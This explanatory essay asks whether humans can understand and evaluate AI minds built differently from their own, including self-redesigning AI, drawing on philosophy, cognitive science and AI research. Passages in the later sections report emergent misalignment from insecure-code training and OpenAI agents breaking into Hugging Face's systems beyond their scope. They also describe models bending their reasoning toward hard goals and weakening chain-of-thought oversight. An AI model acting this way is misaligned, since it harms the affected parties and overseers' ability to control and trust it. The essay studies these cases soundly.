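# Can humans understand minds built differently from their own? Limits on evaluating self-improving AI

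## What it means to understand a mind built differently

Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how one thinking being can work out what another will do, and why. People mostly do this by analogy with themselves. Someone who sees a colleague look at the clock and reach for a coat concludes that the colleague wants to go home, and is usually right, because the two have the same kind of brain and lead similar lives. It is less clear how to understand a mind that is built differently. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical problem, because engineers must decide whether a system is fit for use when it may reach its answers by steps that no human brain goes through. The hardest case is AI that redesigns itself, since what its makers learned about the old design may not hold for the new one.

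Here, a "mind" is any system that takes in information, reasons and acts, whether or not it is conscious. A mind's architecture is its fixed organisation, which consists of its parts, how they connect, and the procedures by which they compute and learn. It does not include what the mind has learned. For example, Finnish and Zulu speakers have learned different languages but share an architecture, while a chess program has a different one.

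### Same output, different insides

Insertion sort and merge sort are two programs that put a list of numbers in order. Insertion sort goes through the list from left to right, moving each number back past any larger ones. Merge sort splits the list in half repeatedly until only single numbers remain, then merges the pieces, always taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort passes through 2, 5, 4, 1 and 2, 4, 5, 1 before reaching 1, 2, 4, 5. Merge sort makes the pairs 2, 5 and 1, 4 and merges them. Both always produce the same sorted list, so a table of inputs and outputs, however long, will not show which program produced it.

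Timing might distinguish two sorting programs that produce the same output. On a thousand numbers in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 10,000. How much an observer can learn about a program's method from its behaviour therefore depends a good deal on whether running time counts as behaviour. But timing only narrows the possibilities, because many different methods run at similar speeds.

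A system can even score higher on a test while understanding less. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes the distance as half of *g* (the acceleration due to gravity) times the time squared, ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. But only EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, which also applies to times missing from the table.

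### Three levels and three stances

Through studying vision, the neuroscientist David Marr came to a similar distinction between describing what brain cells do and explaining it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he recalls that physiologists had found single brain cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but this did not enable anyone to program a hand detector. His own theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements, left him equally dissatisfied because, even if it was correct, an engineer could not learn from it how to program a mechanical arm.

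Marr's remedy was to study an information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is the task, which covers what the device does and why. The register adds because the rules that shoppers find fair, such as buying nothing costs nothing, are the rules of addition. The middle level is the algorithm and the way the device represents numbers. The teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* describe the register as adding the last digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical implementation in wires and transistors.

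Someone who understands the task can judge the machine by whether its total is right. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict what a dropped carry would do to the bill, and someone who knows the hardware can predict what happens when a transistor burns out. The two sorting programs perform the same task but use different algorithms. In an earlier version with four levels, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, held that the problem determines the nature of the computation, while the mechanisms depend on the available hardware. If that is right, understanding of the task can carry over between machines that have little else in common.

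The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from prediction instead. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three "stances" that a person can take towards a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, the person predicts from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. This works in principle for anything and is the only way to foresee a breakdown, but for a computer the calculation is hopelessly large.
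- From the design stance, the person assumes that each part does its job and follows the program through. The prediction fails if a part malfunctions.
- From the intentional stance, the person treats the machine as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do the sensible thing.

The design stance explains how the parts produce the result, while the intentional stance gives reasons for a move without explaining the mechanism. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to follow, so an opponent's best hope was to look for the strongest move and expect the machine to play it. He acknowledged that this method is precarious, because it fails when the program has a design weakness, when the person is wrong about the program's goals or information, or when the person plays too poorly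 to find the best move.

None of this depends on the subject being a machine or a human. Dennett imagined a planet whose inhabitants resemble people in no obvious way. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can work out what they need to survive, which information would help them get it, and so what they will probably do. He conceded that this is a kind of anthropomorphism, but an innocent one, since it carries over only the ideas of rationality, perception and action. Such predictions do require some grounds for supposing that the creatures are well designed for a known end, which their needs and evolutionary history provide.

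### Predicting, explaining and checking

Understanding a system can mean at least three things: being able to predict what it will do, explain how it does it, or check that it has a stated property, such as that a sorting program never loses a number. One common test of an explanation, which Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher James Woodward, is whether it lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different.

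People can have any of these without the others. Physicists can write down the equations of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) but still can't predict where it will be in a few minutes, because tiny errors in the starting position grow so fast. Anyone with a calculator can check that two numbers multiply to a third without knowing how somebody found them. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave an example of prediction without explanation. He imagined Martians who could predict every motion of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, down to the individual particles. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other finger movements and vocal cord vibrations would have placed the same order.

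Scientific understanding and reliable performance are separate aims in AI research. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, includes predictability and explainability among the criteria for understanding and lists reliable performance separately. He argues that modern AI has advanced mainly by pursuing performance, while theory has lagged behind.

A small electronic circuit shows how this can happen. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) set out to evolve, rather than design, a circuit that gives one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. He used a 10 by 10 corner of a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and encoded every possible wiring of that corner as a string of 1,800 bits. Many people thought the task impossible because the circuit had no clock and a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds,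 while the tones' periods are about a hundred thousand times longer.

A computer program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones. It did not score the layout. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by recombining and mutating parents picked by rank. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly from one voltage to the other whenever the tone changed.

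Thompson easily checked that the circuit worked by watching its output on an oscilloscope and sweeping the input through other frequencies, which showed a comfortable margin for error. Explaining how it worked was harder. He held cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which ones the circuit needed. The working circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing the value of one of them ruined the performance. Thompson suspected that they influenced the circuit through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

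The circuit also relied on conditions that no designer had chosen. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had been exposed to during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. On a different patch of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another hundred generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

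A later article, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, considers whether anyone needs to understand bizarre circuits that work, and it partly explains this one. The unconnected cells lie beside the paths of timing-critical signals and alter their delays. But the core of the timing mechanism remained obscure. The circuit appeared completely inactive during each pulse of the tone, yet it responded correctly to the pulse's length, and neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The investigators found that every pulse resets the circuit to a fixed state, which makes a sudden failure after months of good service very unlikely. This partial explanation provided a useful check that the original tests could not, because each lasted only a few seconds.

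### The space of possible minds

Thompson's 32 cells are not a mind, but they form a kind of circuit that engineers do not normally consider. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesize that engineers using conventional methods work within constrained regions of the design space and never consider most of the circuits that could exist.

The computer scientist and philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a similar picture of minds in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted to compare systems by what they can and cannot do instead of dividing the world into things with minds and things without. He expected the resulting map to have "not two but many extremes", with many breaks and no single scale from simple to clever. AI researchers now commonly use the phrase "space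 of possible minds". In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that the space includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of requirements and argued that no single architecture is right, because different designs suit different requirements, usually with trade-offs.

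On this view, the human mind is one of very many possible kinds of mind, so we learn little about another mind from knowing only that it is different from a human one.

### Neural networks and systems that change themselves

Most current AI systems use neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer of units. To set the weights, a training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the architecture, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody picks the individual weights.

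The resemblance to Thompson's method is plain, but there is one difference. As Nguyen points out, mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so it has no equivalent of the unexplained influence between cells. Every number can be inspected, but there may be trillions of them, in deeply nested functions.

Most of today's language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention calculates how much information each position should draw from the others. Developers train a language model, which is a kind of network, to predict the next token of a text. The model writes by adding a token and then predicting again from the longer text. Further training can make it an assistant or a problem solver. Its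 chain of thought is the text it writes while reasoning, before its answer. Two language models can both be transformers and still have entirely different weights (the numbers set during training), much as two people with the same kind of brain have learned different things.

Self-modification means that a system changes some part of this arrangement, and how much changes varies a great deal:

- **The code around the model.** The network stays as it was, while the system rewrites the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, or the program that stores its notes and decides when to try again. Systems that do this already exist.
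- **The weights.** The architecture stays, but behaviour can shift anywhere, including in places that nobody meant to touch.
- **The architecture.** New parts or new connections replace the old ones, and the old weights may have no place in the result.
- **The learning procedure.** The system alters the rule that adjusts its weights or the measure of error that the rule serves. The effects show only after further training. Because the way a mind learns belongs to its architecture in the broad sense, this too is a change of architecture.

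The system that results from such a change is the original system's successor, and the test, person or program that decides whether to accept the change is the evaluator. Self-improvement is recursive when each gain also makes the system better at producing the next.

### An argument that evaluation must fail

If evaluators have to understand what they evaluate, a system that keeps redesigning itself looks like bad news for them. The case has four premises:

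1. Humans understand minds only by modelling them on their own.
2. Such a model is reliable only where the two minds share an architecture.
3. AI that redesigns itself moves away from any architecture it shares with humans.
4. Evaluating a system requires understanding it.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that humans do not reliably understand a mind whose architecture they do not share. By premise 3, AI that redesigns itself becomes such a mind, if it was not one from the start. Together with premise 4, this implies that human evaluation of self-redesigning AI fails.

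## Taking the human mind as the model

Premises 1 and 2 are about how people ordinarily understand others, by treating them as versions of themselves. Here, "the human model" means using one's own mind, or human psychology in general, as the template for interpreting another system. Philosophers and psychologists have two main accounts of how people understand one another this way, and each implies a different kind of failure when the other mind has a different architecture.

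### Simulation and theory

According to the simulation account, people use their own minds as models of other people's. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's move can imagine playing from his side, decide what she would do, and expect him to do the same. She uses her own decision-making but attributes the result to him instead of acting on it. She doesn't need to know how her decision-making works, just as someone can find out what a calculator will display by pressing the same keys on another of the same make.

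According to the theory account, people apply generalisations they have picked up over the years, such as that people avoid what has hurt them, or that anyone who can do long division can add. Many researchers now think people do both.

Simulation should fail wherever the answer depends on how the mind works. A person asked to count the Rs in "strawberry" looks at the letters. A language model receives the word as tokens, so it has no row of letters to look at, and capable models have got this question wrong. The observer can pretend to know less than she does, but she can't replace her own way of reading. Simulation works well when the task determines the answer, because any competent system will get 391 for 17 times 23. The observer should therefore be better at predicting a strange mind's successes than its mistakes, which is a problem if she has to evaluate it, because she needs to anticipate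 the mistakes.

Theory fails when a generalisation that is true of people is false of the machine, but people can correct their theory. Someone who has seen language models miscount letters can add this to her beliefs about them, even if nothing in her own experience of reading corresponds to it. Dog trainers learn about dogs in much the same way. If the theory account is even partly right, premise 1 is too strong, because people can learn about another mind without simulating it in their own.

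Premise 1 is more plausible as a claim about habit. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that a person's own mental life is especially easy to use as a reference point when something else behaves in an ambiguous or complex way. They cite Heider and Simmel's classic experiment, in which people who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and escape.

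### Errors in both directions

Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties to things that are not human. It becomes a bias when it is unjustified. The best-known case in computing is the ELIZA effect, named after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, whose users credited it with understanding and empathy because of fairly superficial cues in its replies. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) write in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* that technical training does not prevent anthropomorphism. They found that human-like terms were common and increasingly frequent across hundreds of thousands of research articles.

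The opposite error is to deny that a system has an ability because it does not show it as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "anthropocentric bias" for judging language models by human standards without adequate justification and refusing to recognise a real competence that differs from the human one. They suspect that researchers fall into this bias while reasonably trying to avoid anthropomorphism.

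The distinction between competence and performance, from linguistics and developmental psychology, helps with both errors. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is how it behaves when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet infants stare for measurably longer, as if surprised, when psychologists present a puppet show in which an object floats without support. Perhaps they drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

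Firestone asks researchers to make the same allowance for machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". These networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "grey and black bars", so their odd choices don't prove that they see nothing the way people do. When Zhou and Firestone imposed a similar restriction on people, the participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Elsayed and colleagues instead put human limits on the machines. They placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes to a photograph of a cat that would still make the networks classify it as a dog. The changes that worked added doglike features, and people who glimpsed the altered picture also took it for a dog.

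A fair test can also confirm a difference. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and all nine scored at or near chance. The networks did well on other relations, such as whether one shape enclosed another. The limits of human eyesight could not explain the gap, since people did better, and neither could the answer format, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone therefore interpreted the gap as a deep difference between people and networks of that design.

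Some tests comparing language models with people have been unfair to the models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching a verb to a distant subject in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the test sentences without any preparation. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on.

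The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Hu and Frank asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. They also measured directly which sentence each model treated as more probable. The direct measure often gave better results, apparently because a speaker can use grammar correctly without being able to comment on it.

Researchers can also be too generous to the humans in a comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring non-human performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine the machine's score sceptically but hardly look at how the human equivalent was chosen or scored. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that in grammar tests, this might mean requiring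 near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring the slips that people make.

Someone determined to excuse a model's failure can always blame a factor other than the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models equalled or beat the average person at analogy puzzles made from strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that performance dropped, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. Millière and Rathkopf accept an outside factor only if it really lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Counting seems to qualify, and giving the models a counting tool would help show whether they failed because they count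 badly or because they lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is treating a difference in method as a lack of competence. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at it, even if no person adds that way, whereas a system that has memorised a huge table of sums, like LOOK-UP with its table of falling objects, is not. By this standard merge sort is as much a sorting program as insertion sort, although insertion sort is closer to how people arrange a hand of cards. Millière and Rathkopf suggest using human abilities as a first guide to what to look for in a machine, then revising the list as evidence about its mechanisms comes in. If that works, investigators can start from the human model and later leave it behind.

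### What people infer from a model's answers

A school exam is useful because examiners know roughly what else a person who passes can do. A language model that gets the same score may not have those other abilities, and Ibrahim and Cheng count the use of benchmarks designed for people among the anthropomorphic assumptions in language model research. To find out whether a test measures the same trait in a machine, researchers have to check whether machines that score high also have the other abilities that high-scoring people have.

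People make this kind of inference all the time without checking it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used a survey to measure it. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects from law to logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples.

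For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. The revisions they did make were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict revisions from the text of the two questions. Given one pair that had led to a revision and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. People also seem to learn more from wrong answers than from right ones, since BERT's average predicted probability of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

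The researchers then compared these expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the probability that a person gives to a correct answer. Each case earns

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where α is the importance of foreseeing a wrong answer relative to a right one. They divided the total by its maximum, so that scores run from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1 represents someone who will use the model whenever *b* is at least 50%. Setting it to 99 represents someone who requires 99%, as a person might for medical advice.

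At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first with 0.569, and the small model Alpaca came last with 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The difference between 0.392 and 0.379 is too small to support much by itself, but how low the scores are overall is more striking. Under the formula, someone who answered "50%" to every question would score exactly 0.5 at either threshold. Expectations about GPT-4 were only slightly better than this at the low threshold and clearly worse at the high one. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from the questions the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.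 The figure for Alpaca is almost the same.

After seeing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, one of the larger models, solve a problem about household saving, people became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. They also expected a model that had tracked players swapping positions in a football match to answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it did not.

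Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show why this matters for choosing a system. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination that is very rare in people. The second model is better on every measure. But a user who sees it do multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics will get more wrong answers than a user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic.

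Nobody in the survey judged how a *person* who gave those answers would do on the next question, so it does not establish that people were basing their expectations on how other people would do, although this would explain a good deal. The comparison with the eight models also used BERT's estimates in place of human beliefs, and all eight models are now long out of date. People may have become better judges since then, as Vafa and colleagues allowed they might. On the theory account, we would expect this improvement, at least while the systems stay the same long enough for people to learn about them.

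### The persona selection model

Language models are a good test of premise 2, which claims that the human model is reliable only where the two minds share an architecture. A transformer's architecture is very unlike a brain's, but developers train it on an enormous amount of text written by people, and predicting that text requires some grasp of what people are like.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build a theory of AI assistants on this fact. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They start with a network trained only to predict text. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, the network needs some representation of what each of them wants. So it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and a character called the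 Assistant, and this training selects and refines one persona. On this view, the user is mainly dealing with that character, and its traits largely explain how the system behaves.

Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the character a network plays, as readers do with people in novels, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network itself. The human mind can then be a useful model of the character, even though the network's architecture differs from the brain's.

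Their best evidence comes from how training in one area affects behaviour in another. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. This makes more sense if training adjusts the character than if the model has merely learned something about code, because someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is more likely to be malicious. Later researchers used essentially the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, and the broad misalignment disappeared. This is good evidence for the theory because the new requests changed only what the code implied about the person writing it.

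Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment, and the same pattern appears when the network processes quotations from morally dubious characters. The theory also explains some odd behaviour. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

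Other behaviour does not look human at all. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its chain of thought that it does, but began its answer by calling the equation incorrect, then apologised and called it true. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received inconsistent stage directions and so fails to make the character believable. Their best guess is that the network predicts both that the Assistant will say no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and that it will be knowledgeable. In their view, the network is still portraying a human-like Assistant, but badly.

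This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it, while much unhuman behaviour is treated as bad acting rather than as evidence against it. A system with human-like intentions can also do damage through mistakes that no human would make, and the human model is of little use to evaluators in foreseeing them.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters pursue goals. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part.

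One of their experiments shows how hard it is to choose between these views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant. It assigned 88% probability to "heads" and 1% to "tails". Across 50 variants, the network before Anthropic trained it to be the assistant typically put the chances at about even. So the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not speaking. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may have given some of the Assistant's traits to other characters.

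### Pachocki's alien mind

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) is much less willing to rely on human psychology. He argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that the result is too complicated for anyone to describe fully. Because human intelligence came from a fundamentally different process, he concludes, people cannot assume that machine intelligence follows human principles or extends them to new situations as a person would.

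He also denies that machine and human intelligence are directly comparable. A system can be very useful or very dangerous while lacking many human abilities, if it exceeds people in enough others. He adds that the more of these abilities it has, the harder it becomes to tell how capable it is.

Pachocki's example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of their training. This is not clear evidence that they generalise differently from humans. A person who understood why manipulation was forbidden would ideally also see what was wrong with the break-in, but many people keep to the letter of one rule while ignoring its purpose.

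His more specific criticism is of the persona approach, in which developers focus a model on a well-behaved character. If they then train the model hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it may learn to bend its well-meaning thoughts to suit the goal. He believes that recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example. This is also a familiar human failing, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The character an evaluator examines after training may therefore not be the one the developers selected.

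The two positions are therefore closer than they appear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that Pachocki mainly calls the origin and abilities of AI alien, whereas Marks and colleagues are concerned with its goals and dispositions. A system could have very uneven abilities and still have motives that people recognise. The paper also raises a stronger possibility, that a model might use concepts no human has.

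Both sides also expect the human model to become less reliable under similar conditions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that networks can learn to pursue goals without human examples. Chess and Go programs have done this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. They think much more training after the text-prediction stage would give non-human goals more opportunity to develop. Their impression is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they offer no measurements.

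If the persona selection model is even roughly right, premise 2 is wrong about why the human model works. It works on language models because they learned from human text, even though their architecture is nothing like a brain. This is only limited reassurance when AI redesigns itself. A successor with a completely new architecture might remain easy to interpret if it learned from the same text, but one with the old architecture might become hard to interpret after enough training on goals unrelated to how people write or behave.

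### Evidence that would decide

Most of the results that favour the persona selection model surprised researchers, who explained them in human terms only afterwards. A better test would compare predictions made in advance. One group of forecasters could look at a new set of training examples, describe the sort of person who would produce them, and predict how a model trained on them would behave in unrelated situations. Another group could predict the same behaviour using only records of how similar models had changed. The researchers would have to agree beforehand which mistakes count as the model playing a persona badly, because otherwise almost any result could be made to fit the persona theory.

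The test would be most informative if researchers repeated it on copies of one model saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning, to see whether the persona forecasts got worse. A steady decline in accuracy would support Pachocki's view, particularly if the forecasts based on past behaviour stayed accurate. Marks and colleagues suggest that a decline might appear in training for work with no close human counterpart, such as running hundreds of factories at once or handling data from industrial sensors. Reading the model's chain of thought would help to explain a failed forecast, although Pachocki reports that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on this.

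For a system that redesigns itself, the forecasters would have to make predictions about the successor before it ran, using what they knew of its predecessor. If their predictions were accurate over several such changes, that would be a reason to trust the human model for the next change, provided it was similar.

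## Whether some minds are beyond human understanding in principle

People can learn about a machine by observation and experiment even if they can't use their own minds as a template for it. Some philosophers have argued that such study must have limits, because human minds can form only certain concepts, and these may not include the ones needed. If understanding an AI requires concepts humans can't form, more effort and better instruments will not help.

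### What it is like to be a bat

The best-known argument of this kind concerns consciousness. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, holds that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Most bats perceive by sonar, detecting the distance, size and movement of objects from the echoes of their own shrieks. No human sense works this way. A person can imagine having webbed arms, poor eyesight and a habit of catching insects in her mouth, but she is imagining what it would be like for *her* to behave like a bat. Nagel argues that she can draw only on her own experience, so she can't imagine what being a bat is like for the bat.

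Thomas Nagel concludes that some facts about a bat's experience cannot be expressed in any human language, although people have good reason to believe those facts exist. He suggests that intelligent Martians who studied humans might be equally unable to understand human experience, but would be wrong to conclude that humans have no definite experience.

The premise about imagination is less secure than the rest, as Nagel admits in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. He thinks such understanding comes in degrees and is only partial even between two people. For example, he doubts that he can grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, although they have much the same kind of brain.

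But the argument does not rule out learning how a bat's mind *works*. Nagel says that human scientists face no comparable obstacle in studying a bat's nervous system, and that Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. He also separates experience from functions and intentions, because we could attribute the latter to a robot that felt nothing. An evaluator mostly wants to know about functions and intentions: what information a system has, what it is trying to achieve, and how it chooses its actions. Nagel's argument would apply only if she had to check something about experience, such as whether the system suffers.

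He had some hope even there, and proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of an experience in terms that a creature incapable of having it could follow. One could start by trying to explain sight to a person blind from birth. He expected that the explanation would eventually reach a limit, but that it would convey much more than people can now.

### Concepts that a mind cannot form

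Nagel also mentions the broader possibility that some facts would remain out of reach even if the human species lasted forever, because our minds can't work with the right kind of concept. McGinn (1989) developed this idea into a theory in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it.

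His general argument starts from biology. Minds evolved, as bodies did, with different strengths and limits, so a monkey can grasp things that a rat can't. A property can be real even if some creature can't conceive of it, just as electrons exist even though monkeys can't think about them. The human mind must also work on some set of principles, and we would need a reason to believe that those principles allow people to solve every problem they can state.

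McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary "Humean mind", named after the philosopher David Hume, which can form only ideas copied from what it perceives. It could notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated and wonder why, but it could never think of the invisible molecules that explain it.

Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. Electrons don't baffle a monkey, because it can't understand questions about them, let alone the answers. People do understand the questions that McGinn calls insoluble, and their language lets them build endlessly many new thoughts. McGinn's paper contains a partial answer, which is that children often recognise problems they can't yet solve. Children grow up, though, so they are not a very good example. The Humean mind is a better one. Nobody has met such a mind, but it seems possible, and the general argument requires only that it be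 possible.

To show that humans really are closed to something, McGinn takes one case, the property of the brain that explains consciousness. He considers three ways of finding it:

- **Introspection** reveals a person's experiences, but not how they depend on her brain.
- **Observation of the brain** reveals things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no spatial property could make the link to experience intelligible.
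- **Inference from those observations** fails because people form theoretical concepts by extending what they have observed. They arrived at molecules, for instance, by thinking of ordinary objects on a much smaller scale. To explain physical observations, he adds, a theory needs only physical concepts.

The claim about inference is the easiest to doubt. Physicists use many concepts, such as the spin of an electron, that are not small versions of anything familiar. They reached these concepts largely through mathematics, and McGinn himself says that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection. He uses this to describe a possible godlike mind that could solve the problem, but humans can do mathematics too. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, similarly argues that the thesis rests on a naive empiricism. The title of another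 critique, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), points to a useful distinction. A theory might never feel satisfying to people who can still state, test and use it, as many physicists would say of quantum mechanics.

Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, the limit he describes does not come from a lack of brainpower. He says that larger frontal lobes would not help our descendants. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in "Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind", his review of McGinn for the *London Review of Books*, described the alternatives as not being smart enough and being "smart in the wrong way".

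It doesn't follow that people have the wrong kind of intelligence for understanding AI. In later work, McGinn traced the difficulty to the way people have to think, which is to break a thing into parts and find the laws by which the parts combine. A neural network suits that way of thinking as well as anything does, because it consists of numbers and arithmetic that engineers wrote down. McGinn also thinks that people are good at understanding action in terms of beliefs and desires. He attributes to the linguist Noam Chomsky the suggestion that the causes of *behaviour* might be a permanent mystery to human investigators. That would be more worrying for evaluators, but McGinn mentions it only in a footnote, as a different level of mystery from his own.

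### Recognising an alien way of thinking

An artificial mind might still divide up the world in a way that has nothing in common with ours. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. On a common reading, he meant that words get their meaning from the activities that speakers share, and people share too few with lions. Dennett replied that we would probably understand a talking lion quite well, but that he would tell us little about ordinary lions, because language would have made his mind different from theirs.

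In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is supposed to be a system of categories that a thinker uses to organise experience. Davidson assumes that schemes go with languages, and that two languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other. On this view, we could not translate any significant part of a language that expressed a completely alien scheme.

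Davidson questions whether we could have grounds for calling untranslatable noises a language. Treating a noise as an assertion means crediting the speaker with precise beliefs and intentions, and he doubts that anyone could identify these without translating the words. He also considers the suggestion that we might recognise an alien conceptual scheme as largely true but untranslatable. He replies that we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, we explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying, in English, that snow is white.

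Someone might try to reach the alien language through intermediaries. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood him. Developers would face a similar question if they relied on one AI system to explain a more alien successor to them.

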